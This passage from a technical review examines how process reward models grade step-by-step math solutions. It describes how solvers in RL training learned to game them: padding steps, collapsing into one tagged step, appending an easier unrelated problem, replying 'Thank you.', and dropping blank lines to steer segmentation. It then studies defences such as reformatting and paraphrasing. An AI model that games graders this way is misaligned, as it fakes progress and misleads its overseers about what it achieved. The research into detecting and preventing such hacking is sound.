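The longer solution also mistakenly includes 14 in a list of the divisors of 56 greater than 16, then discards the result two steps later. If the PRM penalized the mistake, it lowered the reward by 0.010. In a 19-step solution, it would have lowered the reward by 0.021.

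Finer division raises k/n when the number of rejected steps stays the same while the number of easy steps grows. It has no effect if every step is correct, because the ratio is already 1. It also has no effect on average if the PRM wrongly rejects a fixed percentage of steps, because the wrong rejections then grow in proportion to the step count.

The number of steps also grew under Selective Advantage, a method whose formula doesn't include a step count. The words in a step receive the solution's advantage only if the step is labeled correct and the advantage is positive, or the step is labeled incorrect and the advantage is negative. All other steps get zero. This is meant to avoid punishing good steps in a failed solution or rewarding bad steps in a successful one.

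Rahman and colleagues attribute the growth to the PRM's difficulty with long solutions. It labelled few of their steps incorrect, so most steps kept their advantage and the selection had almost no effect. This explanation applies to successful solutions. In failed ones, a step labelled correct loses its negative advantage, so a long failed solution is hardly penalised if the PRM does not flag its errors, while a long successful one gets full credit. This imbalance may be the stronger incentive for the solver to write long solutions.

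### Collapsing into a single step

A third version, which Rahman and colleagues took from an earlier system called TANGO, had the opposite result. In a solution with K steps, each correct step earns 1/K and each incorrect one −1/K. The method pools the step rewards from all 16 solutions and computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. The words in step k then receive the sum

(rₖ − μ)/σ + … + (r_K − μ)/σ,

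which runs from that step to the last. This sum has a weight of 0.2 in the final advantage, and the advantage from the PRM's overall verdict has a weight of 0.8.

Without a penalty on step counts, the solver learned to put its entire solution inside one pair of step tags. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns 1/1 = 1, while several steps earn diluted rewards. Dilution alone does not quite explain this, because ten correct steps at 1/10 each also add up to 1. Subtracting μ at each step matters too, because the sum for the first step of a fully correct K-step solution is (1 − Kμ)/σ, which falls as K grows if μ is positive.

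A made-up group of 16 correct solutions shows how strongly the formula can favour fewer steps. Fifteen have ten steps and one has a single step, which makes 151 steps with a mean reward μ of 0.106 and a standard deviation of 0.073. The single-step solution gets (1 − 0.106)/0.073, or about 12.2, while the opening steps of the other solutions get about −0.8. After weighting by 0.2, the values are about 2.4 and −0.2. If most steps in the group were wrong, μ would be negative and the formula would favour more steps, so the collapse depends on the solver already being reasonably good.

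The PRM tried to divide the single tagged step into several implicit steps and judge each of them, but it typically labelled the first one correct. The first part of a solution is often easy to get right because it just restates the problem or sets up a variable. Since the tags set the step count while the PRM's verdicts followed its own division of the text, the solver kept K at 1 and consistently received a positive advantage.

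These results are good evidence of steering by step markers, because the solver and the PRM were the same in each case. Only the formula for using the step verdicts changed, and the number of steps rose under one formula and fell to a single step under another.

### Appending a different problem

The structure of a response can also change which problem the PRM scores. When Rahman and colleagues removed their rules about answer format, the solver attempted the assigned problem and then added an unrelated one that it could already solve. In their printed example, the correct answer to the assigned problem is 204. The response goes on to multiply a small matrix by −1/2 correctly, repeats the multiplication, and receives a reward of 1.0.

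With the PRM as grader, training rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. A comparison grader that gave only a final verdict, without judging steps, worked until about training step 400 and then failed too. The response had a second problem appended with its own solution, and the grader judged that one. The success of this tactic therefore does not depend on how many steps the grader counts.

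### Sums, minimums and baselines

Earlier work had found solvers adding empty steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, summed a PRM's step scores and combined the total with a reward for the right answer. The solver, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, began to write more and shorter steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it produced steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93. Later steps were single words or an emoji. Even the emoji scored 0.20, and because the step scores were summed, every positive score raised the reward. The scores for that response totaled 146.42.

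PURE, the training method that Cheng and colleagues propose in *Stop Summation*, replaces the sum with the minimum. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w receives that score as its return, and the steps after w receive 0. A solver can't raise the minimum by adding more good steps. In practice PURE uses a smooth approximation. It multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight,

exp(−rᵢ/T) / (exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)),

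and then adds up the results as usual. T is set to 0.1, which puts nearly all the weight on a step that is clearly worse than the others.

In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the sum collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the average score on five benchmarks had dropped to around 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. PURE remained stable for over 200 training steps and reached 49.3. Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the PRM scoring steps that only plan higher than steps that calculate, so the solver learned to outline a method under neat headings without carrying it out.

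The approximation lets extra steps dilute the lowest score, which can raise the total slightly. If the worst step scores 0.5 and the others 0.7, the weighted total is about 0.61 with ten other steps and about 0.66 with thirty. The effect disappears when the gap between the worst step and the others is large. Cheng and colleagues do not list growth in step count among the problems they saw with PURE, and the effect may be too small to matter.

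The number of steps did affect PURE through the baseline, the average that training subtracts to decide whether a response did better or worse than the others. One option was a step-level baseline, which subtracts the other responses' average reward per step from every step. With b for that average, n for the number of steps and R for the response's total reward, the first step's advantage is roughly

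R − n · b.

Suppose several responses all have R = 0.6 and the others average six steps, so b is 0.1. As in the single-tag collapse, this positive average is subtracted once per step, so a response with twelve steps gets 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, one with three gets +0.3, and one with a single step gets +0.5.

The PRM in these experiments treated a blank line as the end of a step. With the step-level baseline, the solver learned to stop writing blank lines, which is an unusually direct example of steering the decomposer. One printed response works out the length of a triangle's median over many lines, all separated by single line breaks. A person would see a solution in stages, but under the blank-line rule, it was one long step. The response also gave the wrong length, √545 (about 23.3) instead of 30.

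Cheng and colleagues removed this bias with a token-level baseline. It spreads the average over the maximum response length of 8,192 tokens, so the amount subtracted during training no longer depends on the number of steps.

A response can still get a high minimum without solving anything. After about 270 training steps with the PRM as the only reward, the PRM's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The solver had started to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to give empty responses. The PRM scored each step from the text before it, so its scores could not reflect the missing solution. A harmless sentence contains no error, so the minimum was high. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

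Supplying reference answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the average benchmark score to 53.3, above both the PRM alone and reference answers alone (48.3). But in a similar run on Qwen2.5-7B with the weight of the PRM's scores doubled, training collapsed at training step 365, within five training steps of the first long, repetitive responses with correct answers. Treating those responses as wrong did little good, because the solver learned to repeat itself in different words, which the detector for repeated text missed. Taking the minimum of the step scores neither rewards nor discourages repeating a correct step.

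The minimum step score should in principle not depend on where the step boundaries fall, for the same reason that an "all correct" rule doesn't. But a PRM that sometimes rejects correct steps gives the solver a slight incentive to write fewer steps.

### A reward for lines without padding

Rewarding visible structure doesn't always lead a model to add it artificially. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 reward functions as short programs and tested each by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with it. Every training run also used three fixed rewards, two for correct formatting and one for the right answer.

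The most successful function counts the non-blank lines in the model's reasoning. It gives 3 points for three or more lines, 2 for two, 1 for one, and −1 if the reasoning is missing. It does not check what the lines contain. Together with the fixed rewards, it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 43.8% to 64.9%.

Ahmadi and colleagues then checked the results for padding. On the 1,319 test problems, the trained model wrote 6.13 lines of reasoning on average, with a median of 6. Correct responses had more lines than incorrect ones (6.47 against 5.51) and a higher density of arithmetic. They argue that if the model had been padding with empty lines, incorrect responses would have had about as many lines as correct ones, or more. They conclude that the evidence doesn't support the simplest form of line padding.

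The conclusion is reasonable, but the audit was not a hard test of it. The reward stops increasing at three lines and ignores empty ones, so a model gains nothing by adding more. A model could more plausibly exploit the reward by splitting one calculation over three lines, and comparing correct with incorrect answers is a weak way to detect that. Line counts from the same model before training, or after training on the fixed rewards alone, would show more directly whether the line reward changed how the model lays out its reasoning. Training was also brief, at 500 training steps with batches of four, while Rahman and colleagues used batches of 256.

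The audit is still evidence that rewarding structure does not always produce inflation. The structure reward in this case had a low cap, and the model also received a substantial reward for the right answer.

### Which formulas favour more steps

The direction of change usually follows from what happens to the reward when a solver adds one more correct step.

| How training uses the steps | Direction the formula favours | What happened in training |
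|---|---|---|
| Adds up positive step scores | More steps | Many short, empty steps |
| 0.4(k/n) + 0.6y | More steps, if the PRM finds some wrong | Step count rose steadily |
| Selective Advantage | None directly; more if the PRM misses errors in long solutions | Step count rose |
| ±1/K per step, minus the mean at every step | Fewer steps while the mean is positive | One step |
| Minimum, with a step-level baseline | Fewer steps while the average is positive | One step |
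| Minimum, with a token-level baseline | Almost none | Stable at first, then empty or irrelevant replies |
| Up to 3 points for three lines | More lines, but only up to three | About six lines, no sign of simple padding |

A developer who checked only the formula for Selective Advantage would have expected no change in the number of steps. The number grew because the PRM made mistakes on long solutions, and only tests of the PRM itself reveal those mistakes.

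### Format constraints and step penalties

Rahman and colleagues settled on format rules that require exactly one answer tag, exactly one boxed answer and no text after the answer. A response that breaks any of these rules gets a reward of 0. With these rules and a reward based only on the final verdict, training was stable, and the solver averaged 47.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on reference answers.

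The format rules stop the solver from appending problems, but they don't limit the number of steps. The solution that grew from 19 steps to 39 came from a run with these rules in force. A solver could also in principle place a second problem inside its steps, before the single permitted answer, although Rahman and colleagues do not report this.

Step penalties act directly on the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues report the growth in steps under Selective Advantage and the collapse to a single tag as problems of training without such penalties. The two problems need opposite corrections, because a penalty on every step would discourage inflation but strengthen the incentive to use a single step.

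A fixed penalty per step is hard to set, even for the formula that rewards the share of correct steps. With two wrong steps out of 19, one more correct step raises the reward by 0.4 · (2/19 − 2/20), or about 0.002, so a slightly larger penalty would remove the incentive to add steps. But extra steps don't raise the reward for a solution without errors, so any penalty would favor fewer steps. When the solutions in a group are otherwise equal, GRPO would magnify the resulting difference in reward, just as it magnifies the gain from extra steps. Penalizing only step counts outside a normal range would avoid this, but the range would have to depend on the problem, since a competition proof needs more steps than an addition problem. A solver could also stay within the range and still choose where to put step boundaries.

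Another approach, which Gao and colleagues tested in two forms, is to limit the total reward that steps can earn. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold from each step score and sets anything above zero to zero, so good steps earn nothing, poor ones lose points, and extra steps can't raise the total. A solver could still gain by merging two poor steps into one, because it would be penalized once instead of twice, if the merged step scored about as badly as either of them. Their Delta method rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. Most of the scores cancel in the sum, so the total stays bounded however many steps there are.

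*Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) combines a limit of this kind with strict formatting. The solver has to mark each step with a heading, and a response with malformed markers gets no reward for format or for its steps. The same program checks the format and sets the step boundaries used in training, which prevents the kind of mismatch where the tags marked one step but the PRM processed several.

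Their reward uses no PRM. After each step, they measure ℓ, the average log-probability that the solver itself assigns to the reference answer. A step earns a reward only if ℓ exceeds its previous highest value, and the reward is the difference between the two. If ℓ starts at −3 and four steps take it to −2, −2.4, −2.1 and −0.5, the steps earn 1, 0, 0 and 1.5. The total always equals the highest value minus the starting value, here 2.5. Inserting steps that don't raise the highest value adds nothing to the total, as long as the later values stay the same.

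Finer division can still raise this total slightly, because each new boundary adds a point at which ℓ could reach its highest value without removing any. The gain is limited because a log-probability can't exceed zero. The method also needs a reference answer, which Rahman and colleagues wanted to avoid, and it measures whether a step makes that answer more likely, not whether the step is correct. On four text datasets, 3-billion-parameter solvers trained with the full method were 2.2 to 11.0 points more accurate than solvers trained only on final answers and format. These results come from single runs and don't show whether the solvers changed the number of steps they wrote.

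It may be simplest to leave the step verdicts out of the reward formula. The version that used only the PRM's final verdict averaged 41.1%, against 44.0% for Selective Advantage, the best of the step-based versions. That gap is not large, given that two of the three test sets have only 30 problems each. Solvers also did better when trained with a PRM that explained its verdict on each step than with one that only labelled the steps (41.1% against 34.0%), even though both rewards used only the final verdict. Much of the benefit of examining steps may therefore be available without basing the reward on step verdicts. The solver's markers could still influence the final verdict, because the PRM processes them before producing it.

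## Re-segmenting solutions before step-level grading

When a solver's own line breaks or tags set the step boundaries, training can push the solver to mark more or fewer steps. A grader can delete the solver's breaks and insert its own, so that the solver no longer controls the boundaries. This method, called reformatting, comes from work on a benchmark, which used it to give human annotators steps of a similar size.

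### The ProcessBench procedure

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can find the first mistake in a solution to a mathematics problem. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest wrong step in each one or recorded that there was none. The experts identified the mistake by step number, so their answer depended on where the steps began and ended.

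The solutions used blank lines, or double line breaks, unevenly to separate their steps. Some had so many blank lines that the steps were short and logically incomplete, while others had so few that one long paragraph contained several steps. Zheng and colleagues therefore reformatted every solution:

1. A program replaced every line break with a space.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, inserted new double line breaks, with instructions to preserve the content.
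3. The researchers removed any solution whose final answer had changed.

They found that the model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

One of their problems asks for the focus with the larger x-coordinate of the ellipse (x − 6)²/25 + (y − 3)²/9 = 1. The table uses a shortened solution, with breaks invented to show both faults. The sign ¶ stands for a blank line.

| Version | Text | Steps |
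|---|---|---|
| Too many breaks | The foci lie at a distance of ¶ √(a² − b²) ¶ from the centre. ¶ Here that is ¶ √(25 − 9) = 4. ¶ The centre is (6, 3), so the focus is (10, 3). | 6 |
| Too few breaks | The foci lie at a distance of √(a² − b²) from the centre. Here that is √(25 − 9) = 4. The centre is (6, 3), so the focus is (10, 3). | 1 |
| Either version, reformatted | The foci lie at a distance of √(a² − b²) from the centre. Here that is √(25 − 9) = 4. ¶ The centre is (6, 3), so the focus is (10, 3). | 2 |

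Once the program has removed the breaks, the first two versions are the same string, so the model that inserts new breaks can't treat them differently except by chance. This is a stronger guarantee than telling a model to ignore the layout. However, if the program turns each line break into one space, a blank line leaves two spaces in a row, which could still affect where the model inserts breaks. A grader that relies on reformatting should therefore reduce repeated spaces to one.

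Zheng and colleagues reformatted solutions to make human annotation consistent, not to stop writers from arranging text to score well, and their solvers had no score to gain. They state that reformatting made the steps more uniform, but they report agreement only for reformatted solutions, so how much it helped is unknown. Even after reformatting, the first three experts to annotate a flawed solution agreed on where the first error was only 48% to 67% of the time, depending on the source of the problems. For correct solutions, they agreed 80% to 96% of the time. These figures already exclude solutions on which no three of up to five annotators agreed.

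Checking the final answer also misses some alterations, because the model that reformats a solution can correct a sign in the middle or drop a repeated line without changing the answer. This does little harm in a benchmark, since the annotators labelled the reformatted text. In a training run, however, the solver would receive a reward for text that differs slightly from what it wrote.

### Later uses

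In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to scientific and logical reasoning. The benchmark's 3,595 solutions came from 15 models, and their steps varied in the same way as those in ProcessBench. They used Qwen3-32B, a newer and smaller model, to insert the double line breaks, and they also excluded solutions whose final answer changed. They checked 360 samples by hand and concluded that reformatting made the steps more even and left fewer of them incomplete. The model had modified under 1% of solutions. If that figure comes from the 360 samples, at most three were modified, and the true rate could easily be twice as high.

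Sun and colleagues describe inserting new breaks but do not mention deleting the old ones first. The deletion is trivial to code, but without it the model can follow the old breaks, and two layouts of the same words no longer give it identical input.

Long reasoning traces pose a harder problem because they often contain second-guessing, backtracking and new attempts. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM for such traces. It was meant to recognise correct steps that follow a mistake, so each step had to contain one identifiable move. The team followed the ProcessBench method, replacing all line breaks with spaces and having a language model divide the text again. The language model had to keep related material together, separate distinct pieces of reasoning, and control the number and length of the steps.

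Yang and colleagues reformatted only about 2,000 traces this way. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the results, so that the model itself marked steps of this kind in the solutions it wrote afterwards.

### Unstable boundaries and edited text

In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a panel of models reviews a reasoning trace and cites the numbered steps that contain defects. Wang and colleagues decided against using a language model to divide the trace into steps because it might divide the same long trace differently each time and might edit the text while copying it. They present no measurements of either problem. Results from ProcessBench and LSR-Ben suggest that editing is rare on solutions averaging about 5 to 21 steps, but the traces in *Reasoning Jury* averaged about 13,000 tokens, which gives a model far more chances to change something.

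Comparing the divided solution with the original can catch any edits the model made. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-70B to divide each solution into tagged chunks eight times, and kept only the attempts that reproduced the original text exactly. A grader could run the same check and retry after a failure. It could also number the sentences and ask the model only for the numbers at which new steps begin. The model could not then edit the text, and the grader would not have to pay for a second copy of a 13,000-token trace.

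If re-segmentation repeatedly fails, a benchmark can discard the solution. But if a training run excluded such responses from the update, a solver could escape a low reward by writing text that the re-segmenting model tends to miscopy.

Unstable boundaries are harder to deal with, and none of these studies reports how often two runs agree. A simple measure would be 2m/(a + b), where a and b are the numbers of breaks in the two runs and m is the number they share. If one run had eight breaks and the other had six, with five in common, the score would be 10/14, or 0.71. Always choosing the model's most probable output would largely remove the variation between runs on identical text, but changing a few words in the text could still move a boundary.

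Random boundaries add noise to any reward that counts steps, though they don't favour any layout and so don't teach a solver to use one. If a reward includes 0.4 times the share of correct steps, a solution with two wrong steps gets 0.358 from this term when the model splits it into 19 steps and 0.347 when it splits it into 15. GRPO would magnify this difference in a group of otherwise equal solutions.

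### A rule based on punctuation

Wang and colleagues also object to cutting at every blank line. The cut can fall inside a piece of code, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases, and the rule fails when a model uses single line breaks instead. They would prefer a model trained specifically to segment reasoning, but without one, they cut only where a blank line follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark.

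This rule keeps an equation attached to the sentence that introduces it, provided that the sentence ends in a colon. It still depends on characters that the solver chooses, as a constructed solution of four lines shows:

- The two roots add up to 7:
- r + s = 7
- One root is 3, so the other is 4.
- Their product is therefore 12.

| What the writer does | Steps, cutting at every blank line | Steps, cutting at end punctuation and a blank line |
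|---|---|---|
| Puts a blank line between all four lines | 4 | 2 |
| Also ends every line with a full stop | 4 | 4 |
| Uses blank lines but leaves out the full stop after "4" | 4 | 1 |
| Uses single line breaks | 1 | 1 |

The writer can still get any number of steps from one to four without changing the mathematics. Formatting can also prevent a cut by accident, because a line that ends in bold type may have an asterisk instead of a full stop just before the blank line. The solver that learned to stop writing blank lines under a step-level baseline would defeat this rule the same way it defeated the simpler one.

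The rule suits Wang and colleagues' purpose, which was to let reviewers point to a passage in a trace that nobody had optimized against the rule. It also copies the text exactly and gives the same boundaries every time. But they acknowledge that any rate per step depends on how finely the rule divides the trace. In 1,920 traces from one model, the panel flagged 8,711 of 295,453 steps, or 2.9%. If a different rule had cut every step in two, and each defect had fallen in only one half, the rate would have been about 1.5%. The number of defects per trace is less sensitive to how the trace is divided. The panel found an average of 0.99 defects in traces with the right answer and 4.86 in traces with the wrong one.

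*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more complex rule. It splits the text at blank lines, then before any sentence that opens with a word such as "So", "Wait" or "However", and finally merges any segment of fewer than 12 words into the one before it. The minimum length helps prevent padding because a step like "Solve" can't stand alone. A writer who knew the rule could still create extra steps by starting longer sentences with "So".

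### Letting the solver mark its own steps

Xiong and colleagues had the same complaint about blank lines but chose the opposite remedy. Their solver put blank lines around equations, which separated each equation from its explanation. In one example, the blank-line rule cuts a passage into five pieces, while their method keeps it within a single chunk.

They wrote rules for a good chunk, which should serve one purpose, follow an unbroken line of reasoning, and end when the solution enters a new phase. Llama-3.1-70B used these rules to tag the chunks in correct solutions written by Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each Qwen model on its own tagged solutions.

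The average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for the smaller model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the larger one, compared with splitting the original models' solutions at blank lines. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, hardly changed with the larger steps (44.2% to 44.7% for the smaller model, and 73.3% before and after for the larger). Having fewer steps also reduced the computation needed for labeling, since Xiong and colleagues estimated each step's value by having the solver complete the solution from that point 16 times.

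This leaves the solver in charge of how its own work is split for the judge. Fine-tuning teaches it to split solutions sensibly, but nothing stops it from switching to another way of splitting that earns more reward. The solvers that learned to inflate their steps, or to put everything in one pair of tags, had also started from examples with sensible tags.

Xiong and colleagues did not use their judge's scores as a reward in reinforcement learning for the solver, so their experiments don't test this. Instead, they used the scores to choose fine-tuning data, taking the solution with the highest average chunk score from several correct solutions to each problem. This improved the solver's average accuracy on two test sets to 63.0% with the best version of the judge, compared with 60.9% when they selected only by the final answer. But the average chunk score also depends on how the solver divides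 its work, so several rounds of this selection could gradually favour whatever chunking scores well.

### A judge that keeps redundant steps separate

*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward to solutions with a wrong final answer. For the others, the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the reasoning into steps itself and labels each one as useful, mechanical (routine calculation), redundant, a reversion (needless doubt about something correct) or an error.

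With N for the number of steps, u for the share that are useful, and m, d, v and e for the shares that are mechanical, redundant, reversions and errors, the reward is

u · (1 − 0.05m)(1 − 0.20d)(1 − 0.25v)(1 − 0.40e) / (1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1)).

A language model that splits a long trace into steps may list an idea once even though the solver repeated it three times. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues prompt Gemini 3 Flash, a second judge they use to evaluate the trained model, to start a new step each time the solver repeats an idea and to list checks and hesitations as separate steps. The prompt also forbids merging similar steps and judging them at this stage.

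The following table applies the reward formula to a made-up solution. It assumes that if a useful step is split in two, the judge labels both halves as useful, and that a useful step remains useful when it also contains a calculation.

| How the judge divides the solution | N | u | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six useful steps, four mechanical | 10 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Solver adds five repeats; judge keeps them separate | 15 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
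| Solver adds five repeats; judge merges them with the originals | 10 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Judge divides each useful step in two | 16 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Judge merges the calculations into the useful steps | 6 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Under some rewards, telling the grader to keep repeated steps separate penalizes padding, while merging them removes the penalty. But if the reward is the share of correct steps, the same instruction would encourage padding, because repeating correct steps can raise that share. A developer therefore needs to know how the grader will combine the verdicts before choosing a segmentation prompt.

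The last two rows show a remaining weakness. Although the solver doesn't place the boundaries, its score would still rise with any wording that leads the judge to split its insights or merge its calculations into other steps. The penalty for a larger N is too weak to cancel the gain from splitting useful steps. This conclusion comes from arithmetic, not from anything Liu and colleagues observed.

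Their results suggest that the training improved the reasoning. The share of useful steps was 64.5%, compared with 56.8% for a solver trained only on final answers. More persuasively, three mathematicians compared 200 pairs of correct solutions from the two solvers, and the majority preferred SCOPE-RL's in 141. They judged whole solutions for qualities such as clarity and conciseness, so their preferences didn't depend on any step count.

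The segmentation has less support. Two experts labelled about 1,250 steps as useful or not, and the evaluation judge matched their consensus 88% of the time, close to the experts' 90% agreement with each other. But the experts worked with boundaries that the judge had drawn. Liu and colleagues say that a comparison of five model sizes checks the segmentation separately. The share of steps with errors falls from 16.5% for the smallest model to 0.3% for the largest, while the useful share stays between 61.6% and 64.2% for the four larger models. This shows that the judge can distinguish weak reasoning from strong, but it could do so with quite different boundaries.

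The evaluation prompt also calls for each step's content to be a description of what the solver is doing at that moment. This description may paraphrase the solver, and an exact comparison with the original can't verify a paraphrase.

### Whether results survive a change of rule

Xiong and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained judges from their 1.5-billion-parameter model, using steps split either by the blank-line rule or by the solver itself, and compared them by their ProcessBench score, which combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. Absolute labels mark a step as good if any completion from it reaches the right answer, and relative labels compare the success rates before and after the step.

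| How the judge learned | Trained on blank-line steps | Trained on the solver's chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, absolute labels | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Fine-tuning, relative labels | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, absolute labels | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, relative labels | 31.0 | 36.2 |

The rule made almost no difference to the fine-tuned judges but a difference of about four to five points to the others. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to noisy, uninformative steps. The judges in the last two rows also explained each verdict before giving it, and an explanation may benefit more from a complete step. Alternatively, the chunks may simply have resembled the test. ProcessBench's reformatted solutions average between five and nine steps, which may have favored judges trained on larger steps.

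Other studies found less sensitivity. Zhai and colleagues measured how much of a correct trace a model could have skipped. They cut the trace off after each step, forced the model to answer, and found the earliest point at which it answered correctly. By step count, the skippable part ranged from 61% to 93% across four models and two sets of problems. For DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a smaller model distilled from R1, counting words instead of steps changed the figures by less than five percentage points. A few long steps at the start of the trace therefore don't explain the result, although both measures use the same cutting points.

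In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) cut traces at blank lines and calculate the model's average uncertainty during each step. Choosing the one trace out of five with the smoothest changes between steps raised one model's accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems from 40% to 53%. They report that their findings also hold for other ways of dividing the traces.

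All of these comparisons apply different rules to text written without those rules in mind. A result can pass such a test and still be easy to steer, because a solver in training faces one fixed rule and can adapt to it. In their main accuracy tests, Wang and colleagues kept the human annotators' step boundaries. That was right for comparing judges fairly, but it means their accuracy figures don't depend on their punctuation rule.

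### What reformatting leaves to the writer

Reformatting removes the solver's line breaks, and its step tags too if the grader deletes them. It would therefore undo both collapses into a single step seen in training. With the breaks gone, a new model would divide the solution roughly as it divides any other.

Labels such as "Step 4:" survive the ProcessBench procedure because it removes only line breaks. A model that inserts new breaks will very likely put one before each label, so the solver regains much of its control over where steps begin. A program can delete standard labels but will have more trouble with phrases such as "Next, we simplify" or "Let us now turn to the second case", which can also be a natural part of a good explanation.

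Re-segmenting also preserves redundancy. If a solver opens with a remark about needing to understand the problem, a model instructed to preserve the content has to keep it. Merging the remark into the first real step leaves the step count unchanged, but making it a separate step credits the solver with a correct step that adds nothing to the solution. The reformatting prompt could prevent this by requiring every step to make progress, but the model would then be judging the content while dividing it.

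Reformatting also keeps the text in the same order, so a solver can still place a doubtful inference in the middle of a long, correct calculation. The model may well put both in one step, and a PRM might pass that step because most of its algebra is sound. Reformatting also doesn't address solvers that append an easier problem or reply "Thank you."

None of these studies trained a solver against a grader that reformats its solutions. Such a solver would gain nothing by moving its line breaks, but it could still gain by using phrases that make the reformatting model insert or omit a break. The low alteration rates in ProcessBench and LSR-Ben come from ordinary solutions, so they might not hold for this solver's output. Language models may be more likely to shorten very repetitive text when they copy it, and a solver under pressure to add steps could produce a lot of repetitive text.

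## Paraphrasing or restating a response before it is decomposed

Reformatting replaces a response's line breaks but keeps its words, so the writer's phrasing and repetitions still reach the decomposer. A grader can also have a language model rewrite the response before decomposing it. In blind paraphrase, a model rewords the response without being told who wrote it or how the grader will score it, and the decomposer splits the new version. In normalized restatement, a model puts the content into one fixed form, such as one plain sentence per proposition, and the grader takes the units directly from that form.

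No published experiment appears to test directly whether either kind of rewriting makes claim extraction less sensitive to a response's form. But researchers have built most of the necessary parts for other purposes, and their results show what the difficulties are.

Layout affects model judges that grade whole responses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers in Markdown with plain prose versions of the same content, and four of the five judges strongly preferred the Markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The study did not split answers into claims, so it gives a reason to remove layout but does not show that layout changes the number of claims a grader finds.

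### Blind paraphrase

The procedure has four steps:

1. A program turns any table rows into sentences, then removes headings, bullets, bold type and line breaks.
2. A model rewords the text as continuous prose, with instructions to keep every statement, including the wrong ones.
3. A separate check compares the meaning of the two versions.
4. The decomposer splits the paraphrase and never receives the original.

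The rewriter gets no scoring rule, because it could otherwise word the text to suit the score. It also gets no evidence or reference answer, because it could use them to correct the response's mistakes.

It is less clear whether the rewriter should get the user's question. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of how wording affects AI reviews of scientific papers, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each section of a paper without context, so that it would change only the style and add no content. But without the question, a rewriter may be unable to tell whether "Apollo 14: February 1971" is the date of the launch or the landing. Supplying the question but not the answer is a reasonable compromise if the grader also checks for added content.

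Paraphrasing instructions have to preserve the strength of each statement. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) has a model edit research papers to test programs that predict whether a conference will accept them. The model must keep every hedge and intensifier unchanged, such as "may", "suggests", "significantly" and "first", and must not present an aim as an achievement. It can change other wording and reorder sentences within a paragraph. The study separately measures how well the model followed these rules rather than assuming that it did.

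Rewording a response may not hide who wrote it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied language models that prefer their own answers when judging pairs of answers. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced this preference, but the preference recovered when they removed the stylistic differences between the answers more completely. They suggest that models can recognise their own work by its meaning as well as its style.

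### Normalized restatement

In this design, the rewriter lists each proposition once, as a sentence that names its subject and keeps any conditions and hedges. It works under the same restrictions as in blind paraphrase. A program can then count the sentences, so the grader needs no separate decomposer.

A model that rewrites a response into a fixed form is, in effect, also decomposing it. The form specifies what a unit looks like, but the model can still treat "Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit" as either one proposition or two. The prompt therefore needs a rule for when to split joined facts, with worked examples, because decomposers follow examples closely.

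*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a strict form of restatement on sentences from peer reviews to hide whether a person or an AI wrote them. One prompt removes stylistic signals, and a further prompt restates each sentence's core observation as fact in 12 to 18 words. For example, advice to add ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system at a time) becomes a statement that the reviewed paper has none. These prompts are unsuitable for a factuality grader because both forbid hedges such as "may", and turning advice into a statement of fact creates a claim that the writer did not quite make.

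Splitting a claim into fields restricts its form more than restating it as a sentence does. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents each claim as a subject, a relation, an object and a set of modifiers that affect its truth, such as dates, quantities and negation. A grader should include the degree of certainty among the modifiers, or hedges could disappear. "George Mallory may have reached the summit of Everest in 1924" would then have the subject "George Mallory", the relation "reached", the object "the summit of Everest" and the modifiers "in 1924" and "possibly".

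Too many fields cause a different problem. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) examined a fact-checking method that divides every claim into six fields (who, what, when, where, why and how). Short claims rarely contain all six, and the method broke them into fragments too vague to check. A variable-length list of facts avoided the largest losses in accuracy. The prompt for that list requires every name, number, date, place and qualifier to appear in at least one fact, with nothing added.

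### One response through both defenses

A constructed response has the heading "The first ascent of Everest" and four bullets:

- Summit reached: 29 May 1953
- Climbers: Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay
- Expedition leader: Eric Shipton
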